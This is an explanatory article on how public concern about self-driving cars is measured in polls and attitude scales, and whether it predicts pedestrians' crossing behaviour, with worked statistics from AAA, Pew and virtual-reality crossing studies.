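# Public concern about self-driving cars: how it is measured and whether it predicts how pedestrians cross

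## Crossing decisions and attitude measurement: the basic ideas

Public concern about self-driving cars is the worry people report, mostly in surveys, that vehicles with no human at the controls will hurt someone. Pollsters ask about it in general terms. Traffic psychologists ask about it too, and some also measure how the same people cross a road when a self-driving car is coming.

Suppose a woman is standing at the kerb of a one-way street with no signal, and a robotaxi (a self-driving car that carries paying passengers) is a few seconds away. She can step off now or let the car go by. Last month she said in a survey that self-driving cars worried her a great deal. Her answer might well help predict what she does, because someone who thinks the car could hit her has a reason to wait for more room. But she may have been thinking about something else when she answered, such as riding in one,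 and she may cross anyway if she is late for work.

By late 2026, pedestrians could meet self-driving cars in a fair number of cities. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, operates in 15 US cities and lists 15 more as "up next" (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It had roughly 4,000 cars in October (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), but they are spread very unevenly. Bloomberg estimates more than 1,200 in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, against a few dozen in Denver (relayed in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In California, Waymo gave about 51,000 driverless rides a day in September, and its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so pedestrians there will often meet a car with nobody in it (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles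 Are Piling Up*). The Chinese company Baidu counted 30 cities for its Apollo Go service by October, with driverless operation in Shenzhen and Dubai and road tests in London and Hong Kong (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*). A survey question about self-driving cars may therefore remind San Franciscans of that morning's traffic, while most other people have to answer it from the news.

### Measuring a crossing

Researchers break a crossing into a few durations. *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* (Che, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses the four that matter most here to study how 33 volunteers crossed a ten-metre road in front of lines of driverless vehicles in a virtual reality port. The accepted gap is the time between the two vehicles that the person chooses to cross between. Waiting time runs from the moment the person wants to cross to the first step onto the road, and crossing time runs from that step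 to the opposite kerb. Post-encroachment time, the safety margin, is the time between the person leaving the point of possible collision and the vehicle reaching it.

Suppose the woman at the kerb wants to cross a street that is also ten metres wide. The cars are two metres wide and drive down the middle, and she walks at 1.25 metres a second. She is out of a car's path once she is six metres from her kerb.

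| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | She reaches the kerb, ready to cross |
| 1.0 | A car passes |
| 4.0 | A second car passes; she has let a 3-second gap go |
| 4.5 | She steps off |
| 9.3 | She clears the robotaxi's path |
| 10.0 | The robotaxi reaches the spot where she crossed its path |
| 12.5 | She reaches the far kerb |

Her waiting time is 4.5 seconds and her crossing time is 8 seconds. She accepted a gap of 6 seconds, the interval between the second car and the robotaxi. Her post-encroachment time is only 0.7 seconds. If she had hesitated for another half second before stepping off, the accepted gap would still have been 6 seconds, but her post-encroachment time would have fallen to 0.2 seconds.

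Each of these numbers has a limitation. Researchers cannot see when a person starts wanting to cross, so they time the wait from something visible, such as her arrival at the kerb. The accepted gap depends on which gaps occur in the traffic. If the woman would have accepted 5 seconds, the table cannot show it, because her choice was between 3 and 6. Experimenters get around this by offering a graded series of gaps. Che and colleagues offered ten gaps of between 3 and 8 seconds, which mostly grew as the line of vehicles went by. Ye, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Wait or cross?*, showed 603 people a virtual reality video of nine automated trucks with gaps that grew from 2 seconds to 9. The average accepted gap was 5.35 seconds, and about one person in ten accepted 3 seconds or less. When the gaps grow, anyone who holds out for a longer one also has to wait longer, so "longer waits and larger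 gaps" in such a study are partly the same finding.

Post-encroachment time has a different weakness: it depends on what both the pedestrian and the vehicle do. If the robotaxi brakes and reaches the spot at 13 seconds instead of 10, the margin rises from 0.7 to 3.7 seconds, although the woman did nothing differently. In the port simulation, the vehicles braked only when a pedestrian came within a set distance, between 5 and 9 metres depending on light and weather, so the margins there partly reflect the experimenters' settings.

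Definitions of the margin also vary. Ye and colleagues describe it as the difference between the time a pedestrian finishes crossing and the time the next vehicle arrives. On the single-lane road in their video, this gives nearly the same value as the earlier definition. On the woman's wide street, it would give minus 2.5 seconds, as if the car had reached her first, although it passed behind her.

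### Measuring an attitude

Attitudes can't be timed, so researchers usually measure them with an agreement scale. They write a statement, such as "I would feel unsafe crossing in front of a self-driving car", and people mark how far they agree, often from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". Ye and colleagues used five points throughout. Other researchers ask a direct question and offer a ten-point scale.

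Researchers usually want to measure a construct, a quality such as trust that nobody can observe directly and that they have to infer from several answers. Any one answer can mislead, because a person may misunderstand a word or agree for a reason the researcher never thought of. Across several statements on the same theme, these effects tend to cancel out, and what the answers have in common becomes clearer.

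Factor analysis is the standard way to check that the statements do have something in common. It tests whether a few hidden quantities, called factors, could explain the correlations between the answers. If people who agree with the first statement mostly agree with the second and third, but their answers to the fourth follow no pattern, then the first three probably reflect a factor that the fourth does not. In the confirmatory version, which Ye and colleagues used, researchers specify beforehand which statements belong to which construct and test whether the correlations fit that plan. Each statement gets a loading, which in a simple case like this one is its correlation with the factor. Their four statements on perceived risk, a person's judgement of how likely a collision is and how bad it would be, had loadings of 0.71, 0.78, 0.67 and 0.71. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation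 in the answers that the factor accounts for, which here ranges from about 45% to about 61%. The remaining variation comes from what is particular to each statement and from random error.

Reliability is how far a measure gives consistent scores. Most papers report it as Cronbach's alpha, and the standardised form of alpha needs only two ingredients, the number of statements *k* and the average correlation *r* between pairs of them:

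alpha = *k*·*r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

If four statements have an average correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the denominator is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the reliability is 0.80. A common rule of thumb is that reliability should be at least 0.70.

The formula can also be used to estimate alpha from the loadings. When a single factor underlies a set of statements, the correlation between any two of them should be about the product of their loadings. For the four risk statements, those products average 0.51, which gives an alpha of 0.81, the same value that Ye and colleagues report.

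It is easy to read too much into a high alpha. If *r* stays at 0.5 and the number of statements doubles from four to eight, alpha rises to 0.89, even though the statements are no better. Alpha also doesn't show what the statements measure. Responses to four similar statements about trust will correlate strongly even if the researcher has labelled the scale "concern".

Alpha cannot be calculated for a single question, because the formula uses correlations between pairs of statements. Yet concern, a person's stated worry that self-driving cars will cause harm, is often measured with just one question. Che and colleagues, for example, asked people to rate on a ten-point scale whether the vehicle "might suddenly lose control and pose a danger". The question may be a good one, but alpha cannot show how much of the difference between a 4 and a 7 is real and how much is noise. Noise in an answer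 weakens its apparent link with anything else, including how people cross. Researchers could assess another kind of reliability by asking the same people the same question some weeks later and checking whether their answers hold.

### Reading the numbers that connect them

Once researchers have an attitude score and a crossing measure for each person, they fit a model that predicts the crossing measure from the attitude score. This gives a coefficient, which is standardised if both variables are measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people differ. In the truck study, the standardised coefficient from perceived risk to accepted gap is 0.49. So if two people are alike on everything else in the model, but one scores a standard deviation higher on perceived risk, that person should accept a gap 0.49 standard deviations longer. If accepted gaps had a standard deviation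 of 1.5 seconds (an illustrative number), that would be about 0.7 seconds, the same as the woman's margin in the timeline.

Che and colleagues found that stacked containers beside the road, which blocked the view, were associated with shorter post-encroachment times (coefficient −0.492, p-value 0.043). Their coefficients are not standardised, so the size of this one cannot be compared with the 0.49 in the truck study. The p-value means that if containers made no difference, a coefficient at least this far from zero would still turn up in about 4 samples out of 100. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. It does not give the probability that the finding is wrong or show whether the effect is big enough to matter. The 95% confidence interval is often more useful. For the containers it runs from −0.969 to −0.015, a range that includes both a large effect and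 practically none.

A p-value above 0.05 also doesn't prove that there is no effect. In the same model, fog had a coefficient of 0.371, with a p-value of 0.229 and an interval from −0.233 to 0.975. Fog may have no effect on the margin or may widen it considerably, and 33 people are too few to tell which.

The opposite mistake is to test many effects and single out the significant ones. The port study estimated 22 coefficients for each of the four crossing measures, 88 in all. If none of the 22 factors had any effect, about four of the 88 coefficients would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance. One significant coefficient for concern among those 88 would justify little more than testing again with new participants.

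An effect is mediated when it runs through a third variable. Ye and colleagues expected that people who trusted automated trucks would accept shorter gaps. The direct path from trust to accepted gap was near zero and not significant. But trust was associated with lower perceived risk (−0.17), and higher perceived risk was associated with longer accepted gaps (0.49). Multiplying the two gives a mediated effect of about −0.08. To judge whether this could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from their own data and looked at how much the result varied, a method called bootstrapping. The effect was significant at the 5% level, but small. With the same illustrative standard deviation of 1.5 seconds for accepted gaps, a person one standard deviation more trusting than another would accept a gap about an eighth of a second shorter through this path.

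The order of events is another reason to be careful with that chain. Participants answered the trust questions first, then watched the trucks and chose their gap, and only afterwards rated the risk. The model nevertheless has an arrow from perceived risk to the choice. Someone who has just let five trucks go by might well conclude that crossing there must be dangerous. The multiplication gives the same result whichever way the influence runs, so the arrow is the researchers' assumption.

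To interpret a coefficient, it also helps to know whether each variable is an attitude, an intention or behaviour. An attitude is a person's lasting view of something, for example that self-driving cars are dangerous. An intention is what the person says they would do at a particular crossing, and behaviour is what they do there. The 603 people in the truck study pressed a button at the last moment they felt it was safe to go, so the coefficient of 0.49 links perceived risk to an intention, even though the paper calls the outcome gap acceptance. The virtual port study came closer to measuring behaviour, because its 33 participants had to move across the road as vehicles approached, but they used handheld controllers instead of walking and, as in the truck study, no vehicle could hurt them.

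## What opinion polls measure when they ask about self-driving cars

Pollsters usually measure concern with a single question, so the result depends partly on which one they choose. In April 2018, the American Automobile Association (AAA) asked one sample of Americans two questions about self-driving cars. According to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018), 73% of drivers would be too afraid to ride in one, and 63% of adults would feel less safe sharing the road with one while walking or cycling. Only the second question is about people on foot. AAA based its annual series on the first, and most other pollsters also ask about riding.

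### How the wording changes the figure

AAA asks people whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, would trust it or are unsure, and InsideEVs reports the 2025 results. Two surveys in early 2026 asked about comfort instead. Bishop (2026) reports the Pew Research Center survey in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, and Batur and Pendyala report the Transportation Heartbeat of America, a national travel survey, in *America meets the self-driving car*. A University of Southern California (USC) survey asked residents of Los Angeles County to rate the safety of different ways of travelling, and MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) summarises the answers. Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) reports who would try a robotaxi. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* compares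 attitudes across countries.

| Poll | Date | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, in InsideEVs | January 2025 | 888 US drivers | Afraid to ride, would trust the car, or unsure | 61% afraid, 13% would trust it, 26% unsure |
| Marist Poll | July 2025 | 1,542 US adults | How likely to try a self-driving taxi "such as Waymo" | 56% not very likely or not likely at all |
| Pew, in Bishop | February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | How comfortable riding in a driverless car | 71% not too or not at all comfortable |
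| Transportation Heartbeat, in Batur and Pendyala | February–March 2026 | 8,567 US adults | How comfortable in four situations | 24.7% comfortable riding alone, 22.0% walking or cycling nearby |
| USC, in MyNewsLA | February–May 2026 | 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County | How safe from crashes | 9% rate self-driving cars as safe |
| YouGov | November 2026 | People in eight countries | How comfortable with self-driving cars | 73% of Britons uneasy, the most of any country |

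The two American surveys found similar levels of comfort. In Pew's survey, 23% of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable, compared with 24.7% in Batur and Pendyala's. The results look further apart because Bishop leads with the 71% of Pew's respondents who would be uncomfortable, while Batur and Pendyala lead with the one in four who would be comfortable. The answer options explain much of the remaining difference. Batur and Pendyala's scale included "neither", so the 75% who did not choose a comfortable answer include people with no particular feeling. Pew's scale, from "extremely comfortable" to "not at all comfortable", had no neutral option, and only about 6% of people said they were unsure or gave no answer.

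People's comfort with self-driving vehicles depends on how the vehicles are used. In a January 2019 survey, 71% of drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, but 53% were comfortable with such vehicles as people movers at airports and theme parks (AAA, 2019). These add up to 124%, so at least 24% of drivers gave both answers. Comfort fell to 44% for delivering food or packages and to 19% for carrying the driver's own children or loved ones. Someone who answers "afraid" may be picturing a motorway at full speed, and we can infer little from that answer about how they would feel as a robotaxi slows down for a crossing.

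Refusing to ride is also different from being afraid. Kelley Blue Book reported that 53% of drivers in AAA's 2025 survey said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi, fewer than the 61% who were afraid. If both percentages cover the same drivers, at least 8% were afraid but had not ruled out a ride.

People can also refuse to ride in a self-driving car without being afraid of it. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a US survey series, polled 2,081 people in March 2026. According to CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem*, 53% said they would never ride in a self-driving taxi, and 42% would still say no if someone assured them that the cars were 100% safe. Some of that 42% may not believe the assurance, but the others must have a different objection, so a pollster who counts every refusal as concern will overstate the concern. Two second-hand reports of the poll also disagree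 about which group is more firmly opposed. CoMotion describes a further 26% as "not considering it", while hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes the 53% only as unwilling and the 26% as people who would not consider a ride under any circumstances.

A general question about whether self-driving cars are safe would mix safety from crashes with safety from harassment or crime, and only the first has anything to do with crossing a road. In the USC survey, only 9% of Los Angeles County residents rated self-driving cars as safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any way of travelling. But 23% rated them as safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft rides with a human driver. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. The USC researchers also point out that they cannot tell whether people distrust Waymo's technology or how other drivers will react to it.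 A pedestrian who mainly distrusts other drivers has no special reason to wait for a longer gap in front of a Waymo.

Some unease is about jobs rather than physical danger. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026), which apparently describes the same YouGov study, reported that Britons fear job losses most. In YouGov's American poll *Driverless Cars*, more people expected driverless cars to have a negative effect on the job market (43%) than on road safety (39%). YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners feel uncomfortable about self-driving cars but tend to believe that the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

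### Questions about walking near the cars

Few national polls ask people how they would feel as pedestrians or cyclists near self-driving cars. AAA's question of April 2018 is the best-known exception. Fortune (2018) reports that AAA surveyed more than 1,000 adults in the continental United States and that 63% would feel less safe near a self-driving vehicle while walking or cycling. This figure is easy to confuse with the 63% of drivers who, in December 2017, were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. Slides for a Maryland meeting by Averella (2018) of AAA include both figures, which come from different questions in surveys about four months apart.

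"Less safe" is also a comparison, presumably with sharing the road with ordinary cars. Someone who feels very safe around traffic and slightly less safe around self-driving cars gives the same answer as someone who is terrified of them. The 63% therefore measures how many people expect a change for the worse, but not how much worse.

AAA had asked drivers a similar question about driving in January 2017. AAA (2017) found that 54% would feel less safe sharing the road with self-driving cars, 34% thought it would make no difference and 10% would feel safer. The later figure of 63% is nine points higher, but AAA had by then changed the activity from driving to walking or cycling and the group from drivers to all adults. One of Uber's test cars had also killed a pedestrian between the two surveys. It is not possible to tell how much of the difference is due to each of these changes.

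Surveys asked people about being near self-driving cars before driverless robotaxi services opened to the public. In 2019, Tennant and colleagues published a study in 11 countries of people's discomfort with using a self-driving vehicle and with driving alongside one. The study distinguishes between being inside the vehicle and being outside it, but the person outside is driving another car rather than walking.

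The Transportation Heartbeat of America allows a better comparison because every respondent rated both situations on the same scale. The question was "How comfortable would you feel in each of the following situations", and the options ran from "very uncomfortable" to "very comfortable". The results show that 24.7% were comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, 24.5% driving alongside one, 22.0% walking or cycling near one and 16.1% sharing a ride in one with strangers. With 8,567 respondents, the 2.7-point gap between riding alone and walking or cycling nearby is probably real, though small.

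Pollsters could use answers about riding to estimate how comfortable the public is on foot, because the national totals are similar. But similar totals reveal little about individuals. If 24.7% of people are comfortable riding in a self-driving car and 22.0% are comfortable walking or cycling near one, the share comfortable with both could be anything from zero to 22.0%. The overlap is probably large, since people who like the technology in one setting tend to like it in others, but predicting how a particular pedestrian will cross still requires that person's own answer about walking.

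A question that asks about walking and cycling together also combines two different situations. A cyclist may share a lane with a self-driving car for several minutes, with the car behind, while a pedestrian usually deals with it for a few seconds and can choose to let it pass. Someone who cycles every day and someone who never does may have different situations in mind when they answer.

Batur and Pendyala's survey also included a statement about crossing, which is rare in a national poll. Respondents rated how far they agreed that they would cross more readily in front of a self-driving car than in front of one with a human driver. About one in five agreed. An earlier version of their brief gave the figure as one in four and included a reason in the statement, that respondents trust the car is programmed to stop. That wording combines two claims, so someone who would cross more readily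 because the car drives slowly, and who has no view about its programming, cannot answer accurately. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because it includes people who would cross in front of either car and people who would cross in front of neither. Still, the statement shows that a minority expects to be bolder in front of a self-driving car, which a question about fear would not reveal.

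### AAA's figures from 2017 to 2025

AAA's series on fear is the longest, and reporters often quote it as a single trend. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) reports that 78% of people were afraid to ride in a self-driving car in early 2017, the same as the year before. AAA's own fact sheet rounds this to "three-quarters", but it also reports that 19% would trust the car and 4% were unsure, which leaves about 77% and so agrees with the 78%. The figure was 63% in December 2017, 73% in April 2018 and 71% in January 2019. AAA's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise* gives 55% for 2022 and 68% for 2023, and CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) gives 66% for 2024. The figure for January 2025 was 61%, and AAA does not appear to have published one for 2026.

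The figures for 2017 to 2019 and those for 2022 to 2025 form separate series, so they should not be combined to show that fear fell by 17 points in eight years. AAA polled about 1,000 people by telephone in January 2017 and again in January 2019. In January 2020 it switched to a panel whose members mostly answer online, and it warned in *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) that the results were "not directly comparable" with those of earlier years. In its 2023 release, AAA puts the break a year later and tells readers not to compare the data with years before 2021. Either date separates the two series.

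The biggest visible effect of the switch from telephone to online polling was a rise in the share of people who were unsure, from 4% in January 2017 and 7% in April 2018 to 28% in January 2020. A likely reason is that an online form lists "unsure" as an option, whereas telephone interviewers often record it only when someone volunteers it. People who would have picked a side on the phone can therefore choose "unsure" online.

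One way to allow for this is to exclude unsure respondents and calculate the share of the rest who were afraid. The 2020 fear figure below is 100% minus the shares who gave the other two answers. The 2022 unsure figure was calculated the same way, using the 15% who would trust the car, according to Kelley Blue Book.

| Survey | Afraid | Would trust it | Unsure | Afraid, as a share of those who chose a side |
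|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 78% | 19% | 4% | 80% |
| April 2018 | 73% | 20% | 7% | 78% |
| January 2020 | about 60% | 12% | 28% | 83% |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% | about 30% | 79% |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% | 25% | 88% |
| January 2025 | 61% | 13% | 26% | 82% |

On this measure, fear has changed little since 2017, apart from a high reading in 2024. The calculation assumes that the unsure would have split the same way as everyone else, which may be wrong. Still, it shows that the decline from 78% to 61% could come entirely from the change of method.

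Sampling error makes some year-to-year changes hard to interpret. A poll's margin of error is how far its result could plausibly be from the true figure, usually at the 95% level. The margin for the difference between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. AAA's 2025 survey had a margin of 4.4 points. If the 2024 margin was the same, the margin on the change is about 6.2 points, so the fall from 66% in 2024 to 61% in 2025 may be sampling error. The rise from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023 is far too big to be explained that way.

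The "drivers" in these results are also a selected group. Valdosta Today reported that AAA interviewed 1,140 adults in January 2023, of whom 949 qualified for the study. Those left out presumably included adults who don't drive, who may well travel more on foot. Reporters also sometimes soften the wording. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) describes the 61% as "nervous" about riding, a weaker word than AAA's "afraid".

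Other survey series show different trends from AAA's. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on a separate survey that used the same questions every summer from 2019. Among licensed drivers who knew at least something about vehicle automation, comfort with riding in robotaxis and fully self-driving private cars declined, while comfort with fully automated trains and subways increased. Gallup found no change in people's willingness to own or use a driverless car between 2018 and October 2025, when 19% said they would own or lease one. Over the same years, the share who expected such cars to be common within five years rose by 12 points to 31%.

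*More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, October 2026) suggested that Americans may be warming up to self-driving cars. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* partly supports this. The share of people who would consider using Waymo rose during 2026, but the public's impression of the company got worse. More people may be ready to ride in the cars without thinking any better of them, so a rise in openness to robotaxis doesn't reliably show that concern has fallen.

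### Whether crashes raised the level of fear

The strongest case is the rise in fear in 2018. In March of that year, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the driver of a Tesla Model X died in a crash in California (Insurance Journal, 2018). AAA's April poll found that 73% of drivers were afraid, up from 63% in December. Each survey had a margin of error of about 4 points, which puts the margin on the difference under 6, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a ten-point rise. Among millennials, the share rose from 49% to 64%. AAA attributed the change to the crashes.

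The earlier figures weaken this explanation. Fear fell by 15 points during 2017, from 78% to 63%, which is a larger change than the rise after the crashes. Fear could evidently change by more than ten points without a widely reported death. If people were unusually relaxed when surveyed in December 2017, or the sample was unusual, then the other surveys show a gradual decline through the period of the Uber crash, from 78% in early 2017 to 73% after the crashes and 71% the following January. If the December figure was accurate, fear rose sharply after the crashes and was still high the following January. Two surveys, one before and one after the crashes, cannot separate these possibilities, and AAA had no comparison group of people who had not heard about the crashes.

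The large rise in fear of self-driving cars in AAA's surveys came before the Cruise crash, so the crash cannot have caused it. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just hit, and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits soon afterwards. AAA's figure had already risen from 55% to 68% by January 2023, nine months before the crash, and it was 66% in the survey published in March 2024. In a statement quoted by AASHTO Journal, Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, said that AAA had not expected such a steep loss of trust, but that it was not entirely surprising after high-profile crashes caused by "over-reliance on current vehicle technologies". Those technologies are driver assistance systems in privately owned cars, with a person at the wheel.

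The absence of a rise doesn't prove that the Cruise crash had no effect. The crash may have kept fear from falling back after the jump, or worried mostly people in San Francisco, who make up a tiny part of a national sample. AAA also polled within weeks of the Uber crash but not until months after the Cruise one, when a short-lived reaction could have faded. To measure a crash's effect better, a pollster would need to question the same people at short, regular intervals, so that some interviews fall just before a crash and others just after it. The question would also have to be about walking near self-driving cars, since both crashes involved pedestrians and AAA's yearly figure is about riding in the cars.

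### People who have ridden in the cars or met them on the street

People who have ridden in self-driving cars are much less worried about them. In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had already taken a driverless ride felt extremely or very comfortable with the idea, but among people who had never taken one the figure was only 5%. In the Transportation Heartbeat of America, nearly 72% of past riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. Past riders were also roughly three times as likely to agree with the statement about crossing and to be comfortable walking or cycling near the cars. Overall, 22.0% of people were comfortable walking or cycling near them, which implies about 58% of past riders and 19% of other people.

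AAA has long said that experience would ease people's fears of self-driving cars. In its 2017 fact sheet, it wrote that what will ease drivers' fears is "Experience, most likely", because people who own cars with driver assistance trust that technology more. A spokesman for AAA Idaho later said that some fears "may quickly subside" once people have tried the cars.

The polls cannot show that riding in a self-driving car makes people more comfortable, because people choose whether to ride, and the least worried are the most likely to do so. The Transportation Heartbeat figures let us calculate how strong this self-selection would have to be if riding never changed anyone's mind. Out of every 1,000 adults, 247 are comfortable with riding alone and 753 are not. About 70 have taken a ride, and 72% of those, or about 50, are comfortable. So about one in five comfortable people have ridden (50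 of 247), compared with about one in 38 of the others (20 of 753). Among the 930 people who have never ridden, 197 are comfortable, or 21%, the same as in the survey.

The whole gap between 72% and 21% would appear without any effect of experience if comfortable people were about eight times as likely to have taken a ride. That ratio is large, but not absurd for a service that people have to seek out and pay for. Riders also differ in age and education. In the same survey, 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. The share was 18.1% among people with graduate degrees and 3.1% among those with some college or an associate degree. Younger and more educated people were also more comfortable with the cars generally. Riding may still make people more comfortable, and both explanations are probably true to some extent.

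Polls give different estimates of how many people have ridden in a self-driving car. Gallup found 10% in October 2025, while Pew found 5% and the Transportation Heartbeat 7% in early 2026. The true share cannot have halved in four months. Sampling error may explain part of the gap, but some respondents are probably counting other rides, such as an airport shuttle or a friend's Tesla. Any comparison of "riders" with "non-riders" would then put some people in the wrong group.

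Pedestrians have less control over whether they meet a self-driving car, which makes their experience more useful as evidence. Researchers could study this early in Pittsburgh, where Uber and other companies tested cars on the streets. BikePGH, a local group that campaigns for cyclists and pedestrians, surveyed people there in 2017 and 2019 and asked whether they had encountered the test cars while walking or cycling. In 2017, respondents who had encountered one expected a greater safety benefit from the technology than those who had not.

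Self-selection is weaker here than among paying passengers, but it is still present. People chose whether to answer the survey, and an advocacy group's questionnaire attracts those who already care about the subject. Enthusiasts are also more likely to recognise a self-driving car and remember it, and a nervous cyclist could avoid the streets where the companies tested. The test cars had people inside to take over if something went wrong, so a good experience with one in 2017 is weak evidence about an empty robotaxi.

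Comparing whole cities avoids some of these problems, since few people choose where to live because of robotaxis. Mass Transit reported a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters in which 42% called self-driving cars "a good thing", 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. This is more favorable than the national polls, and people in San Francisco see the cars constantly. But people can approve of the cars and still worry about them, and San Francisco differs from the rest of the country in many other ways. The 9% who rated the cars as safe from crashes were in Los Angeles, which has the second-largest Waymo fleet by Bloomberg's estimates.

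In the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report's survey, 56% of women in areas that Waymo serves were more concerned about the safety of the technology than about harassment or assault by a human driver, InsideEVs reported. Among women elsewhere, the figure was 69%. The difference is consistent with familiarity reducing concern, but equally consistent with city residents having been less worried before the first car arrived, or with women in cities worrying more about human drivers. A pollster could narrow down the explanations by questioning the same residents before Waymo starts service in their city and a year later, along with residents of a similar city without it.

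## Perceived risk of being hit by a self-driving car

Most pollsters ask about fear or comfort, which are feelings. Perceived risk is a judgement of how likely and how severe a collision would be, which people can make calmly. Worry may follow from that judgement, but worry can also come from a news story, a near miss or a general dislike of machines.

Suppose Anna thinks a self-driving car would hit her once in ten billion crossings, but she imagines being killed and tenses up whenever an empty one approaches. Ben thinks one will hit him about once in 3,000 crossings, which for him means sometime in the next few years. He expects the car to be moving slowly and to leave him with a bruise, so he isn't worried. If a pollster asks whether self-driving cars frighten them, Anna says yes and Ben says no, even though Ben would give the higher answer if asked how likely a collision is.

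Expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by severity, doesn't explain Anna's fear either. If a death is as bad as a million bruises, Anna expects the equivalent of 0.0001 bruises per crossing, while Ben, who is calm, expects about 0.0003. If they were asked for a single rating of how risky the cars are, both might say 3 out of 7, but Anna may still wait for an empty road while Ben steps out.

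### Why dread and unfamiliarity raise risk ratings

In the 1970s Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and their colleagues developed the psychometric approach to risk. They asked people to rate many hazards on qualities such as how new each one is and how much control people have over it, then used factor analysis to find which qualities go together. In their best-known early study, Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth and motor vehicles first.

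The experts' ratings followed the number of deaths each hazard causes in a year. The League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 hazards, even though they estimated that it causes the fewest deaths in an average year. Their idea of risk therefore included more than expected deaths.

*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes two factors behind ratings of perceived risk. A hazard scores high on dread if people feel that they cannot control it, that they did not choose it and that it could kill them, especially many at once. It scores high on the unknown factor if it is new, hard to observe and poorly understood. Lay people's risk ratings rise mainly with dread. Unfamiliarity matters most after an accident, because people treat a failure in a system they don't understand as a sign that worse may follow. This reaction is partly rational, because the first death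 caused by a new machine can reveal an unknown fault, while a thousand more deaths on ordinary roads would teach us little about ordinary cars.

Self-driving cars have some of these qualities. A pedestrian has no say in whether a robotaxi comes down the street, can do little if it fails to brake, and can't see what its software has detected. But a collision is immediate and visible and usually hurts one person, so the cars should provoke much less dread than a nuclear plant. A software fault shared by a whole fleet would be more like the hazards people dread. Ordinary cars also threaten pedestrians who didn't choose the risk, but people have had a lifetime to get used to them.

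### Passengers and pedestrians in a British survey

In *Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hulse, Xie and Galea (2018) surveyed 925 UK residents online in 2016, two years before the Uber crash. They asked each person to rate self-driving and human-driven cars, both as a passenger and as a pedestrian. Men made up 64% of the sample, so the researchers weighted the answers to match the population. They excluded people who had not given their gender, which left 916.

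Respondents imagined heavy traffic and rated the risk of each situation from 1 ("extremely low") to 7 ("extremely high"). The survey defined risk as the potential for an accident that would harm the respondent's own life or health. Each rating therefore combines likelihood and severity, so it cannot distinguish a respondent who thinks an accident is likely but minor from one who thinks it is unlikely but severe.

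| Situation | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger in a human-driven car | 2.90 | 2.73 | 3.06 |
| Passenger in a self-driving car | 3.18 | 2.79 | 3.54 |
| Pedestrian near human-driven cars | 3.52 | 3.34 | 3.70 |
| Pedestrian near self-driving cars | 3.20 | 2.77 | 3.61 |

As passengers, people rated self-driving cars as riskier than human-driven ones, but as pedestrians they rated them as less risky. Both differences are statistically significant but small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

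Men and women differed widely in their ratings. Men rated the risk of walking near self-driving cars 0.57 points lower than the risk of walking near human-driven ones, while women rated it only 0.09 points lower. For passengers, women rated the risk 0.48 points higher in the self-driving car, and men only 0.06 points higher. The lower average risk for pedestrians therefore came almost entirely from the men in this survey, and the higher average risk for passengers almost entirely from the women.

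Some of that difference may reflect uncertainty. The midpoint of the scale, 4, meant "not sure" and was higher than any average in the table, so respondents who chose it because they had no idea how risky self-driving cars are would have raised the average. When asked about their general attitude to the cars, 52% of women chose an uncertain statement, compared with 39% of men. People were probably less sure about self-driving cars than about ordinary ones, which could account for part of the higher passenger rating. It cannot account for the lower pedestrian rating, because uncertainty would have raised that rating too.

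Younger people, and people less inclined to take risks on the road, thought walking near human drivers was riskier than others did, but neither group's ratings of self-driving cars differed from other people's. Hulse and colleagues point out that hardly anyone had seen a self-driving car in 2016, so experience with them did not vary with age.

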